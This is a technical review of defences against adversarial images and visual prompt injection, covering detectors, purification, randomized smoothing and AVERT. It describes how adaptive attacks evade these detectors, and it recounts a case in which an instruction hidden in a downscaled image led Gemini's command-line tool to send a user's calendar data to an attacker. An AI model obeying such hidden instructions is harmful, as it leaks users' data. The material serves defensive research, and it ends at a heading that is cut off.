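Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compare the activity inside a classifier with its activity on training images. They write f(x) for the list of activity values that image x produces in one layer. For each class c, such as "dog", they average these lists over the training images to get a class mean μ_c. They also calculate a covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, which describes how much the values usually vary around the class means and which of them vary together. The score is

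M(x) = max over c of −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

The quantity after the minus sign is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the image is from a class relative to the normal variation. A score near zero means the activity is typical of at least one class, and the detector flags images with very negative scores.

Suppose a layer has only two units, which vary independently with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, and the class mean is (0, 0). An image that produces activity (3, 0) has a squared distance of (3/2)², or 2.25. One that produces (0, 3) has a squared distance of (3/0.5)², or 36. Both have an ordinary distance of 3 from the mean, but the second is much more unusual.

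Lee and colleagues calculate a score at every layer, after nudging the image slightly in the direction that raises that score. The nudge makes normal and abnormal images easier to tell apart. They then add up the scores, using weights learned from examples. On a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, they detected 95.8% of images made with a strong attack by Carlini and Wagner at a false positive rate of 5%, compared with 82.9% for the best earlier method. Weights learned only from images made with the fast gradient sign method also worked on more complex attacks.

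The detector also flags images that are unlike the training data. At the same false positive rate, it flagged 96.42% of house-number photographs sent to a CIFAR-10 network. It might also flag a digit inside a full-strength coloured frame, but a service that accepts screenshots, diagrams and artwork would have to let many unusual images through.

### Whether the answer survives a small alteration

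Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, rely on the idea that a model should give nearly the same answer when software removes fine detail from an ordinary photograph. An adversarial perturbation often depends on that detail. They remove it in three ways:

- reducing the number of possible values for each colour;
- replacing each pixel with the median of a small neighbourhood;
- averaging similar patches from different parts of the image.

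With 16 possible values instead of 256, for example, the permitted levels are 17 apart, so an original pixel value of 100 and a perturbed value of 108 both become 102.

The detector runs the model on the original image x and on the squeezed version, and compares the two lists of class probabilities:

score = ‖g(x) − g(x_squeezed)‖₁

where g(x) is the list for x. The score is the sum of the absolute differences, which ranges from 0 to 2. Say that a model gives a clean photograph probabilities of 0.90 for "teapot", 0.07 for "vase" and 0.03 for everything else, and that squeezing changes these to 0.85, 0.11 and 0.04. The score is 0.10. An adversarial version might get 0.95 for "ostrich", 0.03 for "teapot" and 0.02 for the rest before squeezing, and 0.15, 0.80 and 0.05 afterwards, for a score of 1.60. Xu and colleagues squeeze each image in two or three ways and use the highest score. Their threshold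 for ImageNet was about 1.21, so they would flag the adversarial version and accept the clean one.

The detector's thresholds were set on harmless images, with a target of at most 5% false positives, and it was tested on attacks whose makers did not know about it.

| Images | Successful attacks detected | Harmless images flagged | One-step attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.15% | 3.98% | 100% |
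| CIFAR-10 | 84.53% | 4.93% | 20.8% |
| ImageNet | 85.94% | 8.33% | 43.4% |

The last column shows results for the fast gradient sign method. Xu and colleagues suspect their detector misses so many of these attacks because the perturbations are larger than those of newer attacks and mild squeezing does not remove them. Detection also fell when they allowed fewer false positives. On CIFAR-10, they detected 61.88% of successful attacks at a false positive rate of 1.28%.

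In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten proposed detectors and concluded that adversarial examples are much harder to detect than researchers had believed. Xu and colleagues therefore also tested an adaptive attacker. With no limit on the size of the change, the attack succeeded on 68% of MNIST digits when any wrong label would do, and on 44% and 24% in two versions that required a particular label. Reducing the number of colour values gives no useful gradient, but the attacker got around this by restarting the search several times from random points.

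Many of the altered digits looked obviously wrong. When Xu and colleagues clipped the perturbations to a common MNIST limit, 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the success rate dropped to 1% or less. This probably understates the danger, because an attacker could search for the best perturbation within the limit instead of clipping a finished one.

They also tried varying the squeezing at random so that the attacker could not predict it exactly. The unlimited attack then succeeded 17%, 16% and 8% of the time. An attacker who prepared for three versions of the squeezing at once raised these rates to 47%, 35% and 29%, with still larger changes to the digits. All the adaptive tests used MNIST, the dataset on which the detector had performed best against attackers who did not know about it.

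### Response profiles of vision-language models

*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) presents a detector that combines ideas from both previous approaches. It uses models like CLIP, which turn images and short texts into lists of numbers that can be compared directly. Such a model classifies a picture by finding the best match among descriptions such as "a photo of a ship" and "a photo of a truck". An attacker who alters the picture so that the wrong description matches best may also change how well the picture matches unrelated descriptions.

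The detector compares each image with 70 general prompts in seven categories: animals, vehicles, people, food, objects, scenes and plants. The result is

s(x) = Z_T z_I(x)

where z_I(x) is the image's embedding and each row of Z_T is the embedding of one prompt. All these embeddings have length 1, so each entry of s(x) is a cosine similarity: 1 if image and prompt point in the same direction, and 0 if they are at right angles. The detector summarises the 70 similarities, along with a few other measurements, in 43 numbers:

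- Thirty describe the categories, including the average, spread and highest similarity in each, and whether a few categories dominate.
- Eight describe how well related prompts agree.
- Two measure how far the responses in the two strongest categories are from those of clean images, using the same kind of distance as Lee and colleagues.
- Two measure how much the responses change when software slightly shifts the image, blurs it or adjusts its contrast.
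- One is the length of the image's embedding before rescaling.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far link each prompt to those closest in meaning, then add up the squared differences between linked prompts' similarities to the image. If "dog" and "puppy" were joined by a link of weight 1, similarities of 0.28 and 0.27 would add 0.0001 to the total, while similarities of 0.28 and 0.18 would add 0.01, a hundred times as much. A small neural network, trained on clean and adversarial images, turns the 43 numbers into one score, without any change to the vision-language model.

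Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested three models on three collections of small photographs with five attacks. They mostly report AUC, the probability that a random adversarial image scores higher than a random clean one. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing. When they trained the detector on the same attack it was tested on, AUC ranged from 91.0% to 99.95%. For one model and one attack on CIFAR-10, the detector caught 92.85% of adversarial images at a false positive rate of 5%. The category statistics alone caught 74.1%. Adding only the two measures of stability raised this to 88.25%, more than any other single addition.

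The detector didn't always beat a much simpler one that uses only the model's confidence in its answer. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the simple detector had the higher AUC in 6 of 15 combinations of model and attack. The simple detector did much worse on STL-10, another image collection, where its AUC ranged from 58% to 91%.

The full detector takes 29 to 30 milliseconds per image on an Nvidia A100 processor, compared with about 6 for the confidence check. It spends most of the extra time running the image encoder four times, once on the original and once on each of three altered copies. A version that skips the copies takes about 13 milliseconds but omits the stability measurements.

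### Results when the attacker knows the detector

Vashagh and Razavi-Far also tested attacks designed against their detector and four others, with separate adversarial images for each detector. The table gives each detector's average AUC over three attacks.

| What the detector measures | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Response profile | 79.3% | 83.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 69.3% | 73.2% |
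| Distance to the nearest clean images | 69.2% | 73.8% |
| Density of clean images nearby | 68.9% | 75.2% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (how distances to neighbours grow) | 65.6% | 64.8% |

They describe the remaining performance as substantial. However, they report no detection rate at a fixed false positive rate for these attacks, and that is what an operator would need to know. The signal-detection model used for human reviewers gives a rough estimate. If clean and adversarial scores both follow normal distributions with the same spread,

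AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

and the detection rate at a 5% false positive rate is 1 − Φ(1.645 − d′). For the experiment that gave the 92.85% detection rate, AUC was 98.7%, and the formula predicts a detection rate of 93%, which is very close. An AUC of 79.3% corresponds to a d′ of about 1.16 and a detection rate of about 31%, and an AUC of 83.8% corresponds to about 40%. So an attacker who designs for this detector might get past it more than half of the time. Vashagh and Razavi-Far also give few details of the adaptive attack, and a stronger one could lower these figures.

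The attacks were all designed to make a CLIP-style model choose the wrong description. A hidden instruction that makes a chatbot insert advertisements doesn't have to change which description fits the picture best, so these results may not apply to visual prompt injection.

### Other detectors for vision-language models

Vashagh and Razavi-Far describe several other detectors. GAD-VLP (2025) and GeoDetect (2026) measure where an image's embedding lies relative to those of clean images, using the four measures in the lower rows of the table. The adaptive results in those rows are for Vashagh and Razavi-Far's implementations of the measures, and the complete detectors might do better or worse. Another detector from 2026 learns its own representation of images using CLIP's text embeddings. PIP (2024) gives the model irrelevant questions about an image and checks whether the model's attention,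 the weight it gives to different parts of the input, follows an unusual pattern. Vashagh and Razavi-Far did not attack either of these last two detectors.

*VALD* (2026) needs no training and is meant for large models that answer in words. Two detection stages let most clean images through with little computation. For each remaining image, the method collects the model's responses to several slightly altered versions, keeps what the responses agree on and gives less weight to the rest. The paper reports state-of-the-art accuracy on attacked images with little loss on clean ones.

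The paper acknowledges that this approach fails when the model makes the same mistake about every version of an image. An adaptive attacker would aim for this by making a perturbation that survives the alterations. The paper's conclusion and stated limitations don't discuss such an attacker, but they mention a trade-off between speed and safety, because the method misses more attacks if it lets more images through at the start.

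### Why a hidden program can look normal

A program hidden in a photograph of a teapot has to change the network's activity to change its answer, but the new activity may still look normal. The Mahalanobis score measures how far the activity is from the average for the nearest class. If the program moves the activity close to the average for "ostrich", the image will score like an ordinary ostrich photograph, even though it shows a teapot.

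Feature squeezing can also miss a program because the program may barely change the classifier's output. Neekhara and colleagues' programs only had to reorder labels that already scored high for the cover photograph. If a program swapped the probabilities of "teapot" (0.12) and "coffeepot" (0.10) and squeezing completely undid the swap, the detector's score would be only 0.04, far below the ImageNet threshold of 1.21. A real program may produce larger differences, because the attacker trains it to favour the right label strongly.

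Detectors that learn from examples have a further weakness. They learn to recognise the attacks in their training data and may do worse on others. Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained their detector on one attack, projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps within a fixed budget, and then tested it on four others. AUC was between 90.1% and 99.8%, which they reasonably call strong. Yet even a small drop in AUC can mean many more missed attacks. For the Carlini–Wagner attack on one CIFAR-10 model, AUC fell from 99.6% to 90.4%. By the formula above, the detection rate at 5% false positives would fall from about 98% to 58%. All five attacks are meant to make the model choose a wrong description. A program that makes a network count squares has a different purpose, so the drop could be larger.

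Some features of hidden programs might help a detector. Neekhara and colleagues let pixel values change by up to 25.5 levels, which should disturb pixel statistics more than a change of 4 or 8 levels. The attacker also needs one pattern that evades the detector with every input, and gets no answer to any query that is flagged. Nobody has measured whether these features help a detector more than the variety of ordinary photographs hinders it.

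Text in an image isn't an anomaly, because photographs contain signs, labels and captions. To catch faint written instructions, a detector has to find the text and judge any instructions it contains for the model, and none of the measurements described here does that.

### Robust detection implies robust classification

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that detecting adversarial images and making a classifier robust are closely linked problems. Many researchers had turned to detection because it seemed easier. In Tramèr's definition, a detector either labels an image or rejects it. It is robust for a photograph x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every image within ε of x, either gives the same label or rejects the image. Tramèr shows how to turn any such detector into a classifier that never rejects an image and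 is robust at distance ε/2.

Take a photograph of a teapot for which the detector is robust at a distance of 8 levels. An attacker changes it by at most 4 levels. The new classifier runs the detector on the altered image and goes on as follows:

1. If the detector gives a label, the classifier uses it. The altered image is within 8 levels of the original, so the label must be "teapot".
2. If the detector rejects the image, the classifier searches all images within 4 levels of it for one that the detector accepts, and uses that image's label.

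The search in step 2 always succeeds, because the detector accepts the original photograph, which is within 4 levels of the altered one. If the search finds a different image first, that image is also within 4 levels of the altered photograph, and therefore within 8 levels of the original. Since the detector accepted it, its label must be "teapot" too. The classifier is therefore right whenever the detector is robust. Error-correcting codes work on the same principle, since a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

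The classifier is far too slow to use. Each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture could change by anything from −4 to +4, which gives 9³⁰⁷² possible images, a number with more than 2,900 digits. But the construction needs no additional training data, which Tramèr considers important because studies suggest that a lack of data, not of computing power, limits how robust classifiers are. Adversarially trained networks can reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 pictures used to train them, but they do much worse on new ones. If he is right, a much better detector would be as surprising as a much better classifier.

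He also proves the reverse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε by rejecting any image that has a neighbour within ε/2 with a different label. A detector built this way from the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier in Bunzel's comparison, which has 75.28% accuracy at 8/255, would work at 16/255 but could reject or mislabel almost a quarter of clean images.

The theorem doesn't show that robust detectors are impossible. The classifier in the proof is slow, so a fast detector might exist even where no fast classifier is equally robust. Detection also remains easier in that the detector handles changes twice as large as the classifier built from it. The proof needs a measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality, as in the step from 4 + 4 to 8. Tramèr notes that the usual measure for adversarial patches, the size of the altered area, does not obey it.

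### What published detectors implicitly claimed

Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published detectors. For each one, he worked out a lower limit on the claimed accuracy:

accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − (false positive rate + share of attacks missed + error rate on clean images)

He then compared this accuracy with that of the best classifier of the time, tested against attacks at half the distance. For example, a detector by Raghuram and colleagues (2021) flagged up to 20% of clean CIFAR-10 images, missed up to 19% of attacks and had a 5% error rate. Subtracting all three from 100% gives an accuracy of at least 56%, whereas that classifier reached 10%.

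For 12 of the 14 detectors, the published results implied a classifier much better than any that existed. The results for feature squeezing implied robust accuracy of at least 67% on ImageNet, where the best classifier reached 54%. Those for the Mahalanobis detector implied at least 81% on CIFAR-10 at a distance of 20/255, while the best classifier reached 59% at 10/255. Even Bunzel's best classifier, from a later period, reaches only 75.28% at the easier distance of 8/255.

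This doesn't prove the claims were wrong, but other researchers later broke many of the detectors with stronger attacks. Tramèr's main explanation is that most developers tested only fixed attacks and treated the results as if they covered every attack. Raghuram and colleagues did test adaptive attacks, but these were evidently too weak. On MNIST, they allowed changes larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest digit of another class. An attacker could therefore replace a digit with a different one.

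Results for defences with mathematical guarantees fit the theorem well. One certified classifier kept 39% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 4/255, and a certified detector kept 37% against perturbations of up to 8/255.

A detector can pass this check and still be weak. Suppose the model behind the response-profile detector misclassifies 10% of clean images. The detector's best published result, with 5% false positives and 7.15% of attacks missed, would then imply an accuracy of about 78% at 5 levels, half of its 10-level budget. That is plausible, since the best classifier achieves 75% at 8 levels. Yet the attacks designed against the detector reduced its performance considerably.

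### Does the result apply to reprogramming?

An adversarial program gives the attacker correct answers to a new task, so it isn't obvious what counts as an error. For a program hidden in a photograph, Tramèr's theorem still applies if errors are judged by what the owner considers correct. A photograph of a teapot with a faint program in it still shows a teapot, so if the program makes the network answer "ostrich", the image is an ordinary adversarial example to the owner. A detector robust to changes of that size would either reject the image or answer "teapot", and the attacker would learn nothing from it. Such a detector would stop hidden programs, but by the theorem it would be about as hard to build as a robust classifier.

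But a defender who only wants to stop programs doesn't need such a strong detector. A program is useful only if one pattern gives accurate answers for many inputs, so the detector only has to catch most of those images and can miss many adversarial examples of other kinds. The proof doesn't cover this weaker detector, because if it rejected the altered teapot photograph, the search in step 2 might find a nearby adversarial example that it accepts and wrongly labels "ostrich". The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that detecting programs alone is as hard as robust classification. It also barely applies to a digit inside a full-strength frame, because that image isn't close to any photograph with a known correct label.

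Vision-language models raise a further difficulty because a question can have many correct answers. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) prove that if one side has roughly the square of the other's computing resources, every learnable classification task has either an attack that fools all the weaker defenders or a defence that withstands all the weaker attackers. Their defence flags an input when two models disagree about its label. This works because an input has only one correct label, but correct descriptions of the same picture might include both "a cat on a sofa" and "a sleeping tabby". Any detector that compares a vision-language model's answers to altered copies of an image has the same problem, because it must decide whether different words mean different things.

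Gluch and colleagues construct a task with many valid answers for which neither the attack nor the defence exists when the advantage is somewhat smaller. A defender can still succeed on that task by doing extra computation after seeing the input. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) credits Gluch and Goldwasser with a further proof that, for some tasks of this kind, detecting an adversarial input is strictly harder than using extra computation to correct the answer. In Tramèr's setting, detection is never harder than correction if one ignores computing time and the factor of two in distance. Gluch and colleagues build their task from cryptographic tools, and nobody knows whether questions about ordinary photographs behave the same way.

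## Altering an image before the model reads it

Purification alters every image, so a service doesn't have to detect hidden patterns. There are no false positives, but any loss of quality affects harmless images too.

According to *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017), an alteration to the image should remove the perturbation, leave enough information for a correct answer, and still work when the attacker knows about it. The paper describes the methods of the time, including JPEG compression and resizing, as too simple to remove perturbations well enough.

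### Compression, resizing and noise

JPEG compression splits an image into 8-by-8-pixel blocks and describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from smooth to very fine. It then rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a step size, which is usually larger for finer patterns.

A perturbation that randomly raises or lowers every pixel by 8 levels changes the strength of each wave by about 8. If the step is 20 and the photograph contributes nothing to a wave, this change usually rounds to zero. But if the photograph contributes 28, the strength rounds to 20 without the perturbation and to 40 with it (28 + 8 = 36), so compression enlarges the change from 8 to 20. Smooth changes survive better. Brightening a whole block by 8 levels adds 64 to its smoothest wave, which is exactly four steps of 16, so rounding preserves it.

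Resizing also preserves smooth patterns better than fine ones. If software halves an image by averaging each group of four pixels, changes of +8, −8, +8 and −8 cancel out, while four changes of +8 remain at full strength. The same averaging weakens fine detail in the user's image. A black line one pixel wide on white paper turns mid-grey. In an X-ray, a one-pixel speck that the doctor may be looking for drops from 40 levels brighter than its surroundings to 10.

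These alterations can help against an attacker who hasn't prepared for them. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) tested several on a network that labels every pixel of an image. JPEG recompression and blurring made the network substantially more robust and barely changed its output on clean images, but the attack was not designed to account for them. *Countering Adversarial Examples* (2021) tunes the rounding steps in compression to remove as much of the perturbation as possible while keeping useful features, and retrains the classifier on compressed images.

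Adding random noise doesn't remove a pattern. Noise with a standard deviation of 64 levels hides an 8-level change at any single pixel, but a network adds up many pixels. If all 150,528 numbers in an image are shifted by 8 levels in the same direction, the shifts add up to about 1.2 million. The noise mostly cancels out, and typically adds up to about 25,000. Noise is more useful as a first step, before software rebuilds the image or takes a vote over many noisy copies.

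### Rebuilding the image with a diffusion model

A diffusion model generates images by starting from noise and removing it little by little. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced DiffPure, which uses such a model to clean images. It first adds a limited amount of noise:

noisy image = √a · x + √(1 − a) · noise

Here x is the image on a scale from −1 to 1, and a falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise increases. On this scale, a change of 8/255 is about 0.06. If a is 0.9, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32, five times as large. The diffusion model then removes the noise and fills in details typical of its training images, so a perturbation, which isn't typical of them, tends to disappear.

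Diffusion-based purification can also alter details that matter, such as the exact wording of an invoice. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) explains that too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, while too much erases the content. *Localize and Neutralize* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a vision-language model had to add up the prices of two bottles of wine in a picture. The model gave the correct total, $249.98, for the original image, but after DiffPure distorted the price labels it answered $233.98, with nothing in the answer to alert the user to the error.

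In a medical scan, the same process could smooth away a small lesion. *Diffusion models meet image counter-forensics* (2023) notes that researchers have tried DiffPure against attacks on a classifier of metastatic tissue. Stopping those attacks doesn't ensure that the image keeps the details a doctor needs to see.

The DiffPure paper reports that the method did much better than earlier defences under strong adaptive attacks, but acknowledges that it is too slow for real-time use and can't handle colour-related corruptions. *DiffAttack* (2023) later presented a successful attack designed for diffusion purification. It explains that earlier attacks had failed because purification is random, needs a lot of memory, and runs over many steps, which can make gradients shrink to nothing or grow out of control. Some of DiffPure's apparent strength therefore came from the difficulty of computing the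 attack.

### The guarantee from randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, use noise in a way that gives a mathematical guarantee. The service makes many noisy copies of an image, runs the classifier on each, and returns the most common label. Suppose the classifier gives the top label with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B. No perturbation with an L2 size below

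R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can then change the result. σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share of the normal distribution back into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, p_A = 90% and p_B = 10%,

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64

The guarantee works because a perturbation only moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies, and two clouds with nearby centres mostly overlap. With two labels, a perturbation of size ‖δ‖ can at worst lower the top label's probability to

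Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

At a size of 0.64 this is Φ(0), or 50%, the point at which the vote could change.

The radius is small compared with attacks that alter the whole image. A radius of 0.64 allows a change of 163 levels in one number, but less than half a level if all 150,528 numbers change equally. Changing every number by four levels (4/255) gives an L2 size of about 6.1, more than nine times the radius.

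More noise allows a larger radius but makes the classifier less accurate. With σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier labelled 67% of clean images correctly, and for 49% the correct label was guaranteed against any perturbation of size 0.5. With σ = 1, it labelled 44% of clean images correctly, and for 12% the correct label was guaranteed against any perturbation of size 3. The service must also estimate the probabilities from a limited number of copies, so a stated guarantee has a small chance of being wrong.

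### Models that write text or take actions

Voting only works with a manageable number of possible outcomes. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that smoothing is useless if every different answer counts as a separate class. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can write about 10⁹⁴ different 20-token answers. If the model answers that a dog is brown for 90 of 100 noisy copies, but words it differently each time, each wording gets only one vote.

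Their solution is to have a second model sort the answers into a few classes, such as harmful and harmless, or group answers that mean the same thing. A robot that can only choose from a fixed list of commands needs no such grouping. If the second model sorts correctly more than half the time, the measured share of votes for the winning class still gives a valid guarantee. Their proof assumes that the second model makes both kinds of error equally often. If it mistook 20% of harmful answers for harmless ones but never the reverse, a true share of 50% harmless answers would be measured as 60%.

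The guarantee also covers only differences between classes, so an answer containing an attacker's advertisement may still count as harmless. The original problem returns when an agent writes its own commands, because the recipient and text of an email can vary almost without limit.

Seferis and colleagues tested LLaVA 1.6 with harmful requests. Using 1,000 noisy copies took about 38 seconds on four A100 processors. Using 100 copies took 2.8 seconds but reduced the guaranteed radius by about 40%.

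### How AVERT erases anomalous values

Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *AVERT*, change the model's internal representation of the image instead of the image itself, but only when the answer looks as if an attacker forced it.

A vision-language model converts an image into a series of image tokens. Each layer has many attention heads, which pass information between tokens. In the models tested, each head represents every image token by a value vector of 128 numbers. Text tokens receive information about the image only through weighted averages of these vectors.

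Nguyen and colleagues found that perturbations that force a fixed answer tend to push all the image tokens' vectors in a shared direction. When they had the clean original image and could measure this push exactly, removing it stopped 90% of successful attacks of one kind and 54% of another. Removing a random direction stopped about 8%.

In use, AVERT doesn't have the clean original, so it compares each image with averages from 273 clean ones. For each head it computes

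w = B⁻¹(μ(x) − μ̄)

where μ(x) is the head's average output for the current image and prompt, μ̄ is the average for clean images, and B describes the usual strength of the output in each direction. It then looks for further directions u with a large ratio

λ(u) = uᵀC(x)u / uᵀBu

C(x) does for the current image what B does for clean ones. A direction with strength 8 in this image and 2 in clean images has a ratio of 4, while one with strengths of 50 and 40 has a ratio of only 1.25. AVERT combines w and the most unusual directions in a matrix W and removes them from every image token's value vector v:

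v ← (I − WWᵀ)v

If v is (3, 4) and the only anomalous direction is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4).

AVERT removes 16 to 64 of the 128 directions per head, depending on the model. This can also destroy information that a legitimate answer needs, so AVERT first tests the model's original answer in two ways:

- It measures how much less likely the answer becomes once the directions are gone, using the three tokens that lose the most.
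- It checks whether the start of the answer would be about as likely if the user had asked something unrelated, such as the capital of France.

If either score exceeds its threshold, the model answers again without the anomalous directions. Otherwise the user gets the original answer. In one example, an attack made the model describe zebras that weren't in the picture. Erasing those directions made the three most affected tokens about 370 times less likely on average, well above the threshold of about 36. On the data used to develop AVERT, the tests flagged 99.5% of successful attacks and 5.2% of clean answers.

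### Results against five other defences

Nguyen and colleagues used four sets of attacks: image hijacks, self-interpreting images, hidden calls to tools such as email, and a method called VMA that forces the model to produce particular passages of text. They measured the model's usefulness on thirteen benchmarks of clean images, covering general questions, documents, charts, text in scenes, web pages, mathematics, counting and captions.

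They compared AVERT with DiffPure and four defences that work on the model or its answers. GTM, by Zhang, Ma and colleagues, blanks out the 5% of image tokens that most influence the model's internal state. ASTRA steers the model's activity away from a direction learned from attacks. CARE removes a fixed set of directions from every input. ECSO asks the model whether its own answer is harmful and, if so, replaces it.

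The first number in each cell is the average success rate of the attacks, and the second is the share of the undefended model's benchmark performance that remains.

| Defence | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.1% / 100% | 88.1% / 100% | 90.1% / 100% | 87.8% / 100% |
| DiffPure | 0.0% / 68.5% | 0.0% / 67.5% | 0.0% / 89.3% | 0.0% / 69.1% |
| GTM | 1.8% / 90.4% | 0.6% / 91.2% | 0.1% / 80.3% | 0.1% / 95.4% |
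| ASTRA | 81.4% / 100.5% | 81.6% / 101.8% | 1.9% / 73.9% | 22.9% / 97.4% |
| CARE | 0.0% / 7.4% | 0.0% / 5.4% | 0.0% / 11.7% | 0.0% / 55.6% |
| ECSO | 75.6% / 99.9% | 72.6% / 100.0% | 90.0% / 100.0% | 83.5% / 100.0% |
| AVERT | 0.6% / 98.0% | 0.2% / 98.0% | 0.1% / 96.2% | 0.3% / 98.5% |

DiffPure stopped every attack but damaged text in images the most. Qwen2-VL's score fell from 93.3 to 14.0 on questions about documents and from 83.6 to 18.4 on questions about charts, but only from 85.1 to 82.7 on MMBench, a test of general questions. With AVERT, the model scored 92.6, 83.0 and 85.1 on the same three tests. AVERT's weakness is that it flags longer answers more often. The LLaVA percentages are less informative than the others because that model scored only 3.0 on documents even without a defence.

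Zhang, Ma and colleagues say that GTM causes virtually no loss of performance, but their appendix shows Qwen2-VL's score falling from 62.3 to 56.8 on MM-Vet, a test with open-ended questions. GTM also works less well when the attacker's text begins with the same token as the model's natural answer. In that case 24.55% of attacks succeeded, compared with 0.91% otherwise.

With DiffPure, the model gave users the answer they wanted from an attacked image in 75.8% of cases on average, compared with 64.1% with AVERT and 63.2% with GTM. In one example, the model was asked about the breed of a dog in a picture that had no dog. It answered that there was no dog when DiffPure was used, but named a dachshund when AVERT was used, because AVERT had blocked the attacker's text but kept features of the perturbed image. AVERT took 4.25 seconds per input on average, compared with 13.66 for DiffPure, 2.37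 for GTM and 2.00 with no defence.

Nguyen and colleagues tested only image hijacks on the newer Qwen3-VL-8B. AVERT lowered the hijacks' success rate from 95.2% to 1.7%, and GTM lowered it to 10.8%.

### Attackers who know about AVERT

All these results are for an attacker who knows the model's weights but not the defence. Nguyen and colleagues also tested two attacks designed against AVERT on Qwen2-VL, with a budget of 16/255.

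The first attack produced images whose instruction survives the erasure. It succeeded 25.8% of the time when the attacker didn't know the user's question and 22.9% when they did. The second attack was also designed to keep the answer below both thresholds. When the attacker didn't know the question, it failed completely, even with no defence in place. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that evading the tests weakens the attack.

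The evidence for this is limited. The failed attack used only 12 images, and the optimisation may have missed better ones. When the attacker knew the question, the success rates work out to eight of 48 images without a defence and seven with AVERT, so AVERT did little against the few images that worked.

AVERT also needs access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a model over the internet can't add it. It was tested on self-interpreting images that insert advertisements or links, which are easy to recognise in an answer, but not on ones that change the tone. It also isn't designed for instructions written in the image as text. Purification has trouble with those too, because a treatment gentle enough to keep the user's small text readable may keep the attacker's readable too.

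### When the reviewer and the model see different images

Resizing can also create an attack. Many services shrink large uploads before the model receives them. Each pixel of the small image depends on several pixels of the large one, some of which affect it more than others. An attacker can exploit this to make an image that looks harmless at full size but shows a written instruction after shrinking. A reviewer who checks only the full-size upload will miss the instruction.

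*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in August 2025, reports successful attacks on several ways of using Google's Gemini models, on Google Assistant on an Android phone, and on the AI product Genspark. In the main demonstration, a user gave an image to Gemini's command-line tool, and an instruction hidden in the image made the tool send the user's calendar data to an attacker. The tool's settings allowed it to use a connected service without asking for confirmation. Vertex AI Studio, Google's platform for developers, displayed the large original image, although the model received the small version.

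Trail of Bits advises services to limit the size of uploaded images instead of shrinking them. Finding the safest shrinking method isn't a robust solution, because the attack isn't restricted to the three common methods the company studied. If a service must alter an image, it should show the user exactly what the model will receive, even in tools without a graphical display. The company considers it a stronger defence to require explicit confirmation before text in an image can trigger a sensitive action.

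The same reasoning applies to every alteration described here. If a reviewer approves an invoice and DiffPure then changes one of its prices, the model again works from an image that nobody has checked. A 2025 talk at the security conference Black Hat Europe, *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems*, extended the problem to other processing steps such as dithering, which imitates missing colours with patterns of dots. Human reviewers and automatic detectors should therefore examine the image after the last alteration. They can then see a written instruction that shrinking has revealed, but they can still miss a faint perturbation.

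### Effects on a hidden program

The programs that Elsayed and colleagues hid in a photograph depend on exact pixel positions. The researchers scattered a digit's 784 pixels over 89,401 positions, and with the α of 0.05 used earlier, each digit pixel raises a pixel value in the photograph by at most about 10 levels. JPEG would divide that image into roughly 1,400 blocks, so most blocks would contain one digit pixel or none. Making a single pixel 10 levels brighter changes the strength of any wave in its block by at most 2.5, so compression with rounding steps of 10 or more would probably erase much of the digit and distort the rest. Halving the image's width and height by averaging would also reduce a 10-level increase in one pixel to 2.5 levels.

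Cropping the image or shifting it by a few pixels could disrupt the program too. The digit and the program would move together, but both would reach the network in positions the attacker hadn't optimised for. The effect is hard to predict, because image classifiers tolerate small shifts of ordinary objects fairly well.

Randomized smoothing would limit the program's ability to distinguish digits. The program as a whole is far too large a change for the guarantee to cover, but two submissions with different digits differ very little. If they differ by 0.038 in all 600 color values of 200 pixels, their L2 distance is about 0.93. If the guaranteed radius around either submission is larger than that, the classifier must give both the same label, which makes the program useless. To avoid this, the attacker would need a program that leaves the classifier unsure enough for the radius to be smaller.

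Nobody appears to have published a test of compression, resizing, noise or diffusion purification on a hidden program. The closest evidence is the informal phone-camera experiment, in which a visible program stopped working after someone photographed it. The hidden programs of Neekhara and colleagues might survive better, because each word or DNA letter controls hundreds or thousands of numbers instead of a single pixel. An attacker who knows which alteration a service uses can also include it when optimising the program. Varying the alteration at random would make this harder, because one program would have to work under many versions of it.

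## Detecting an attack from a series of queries

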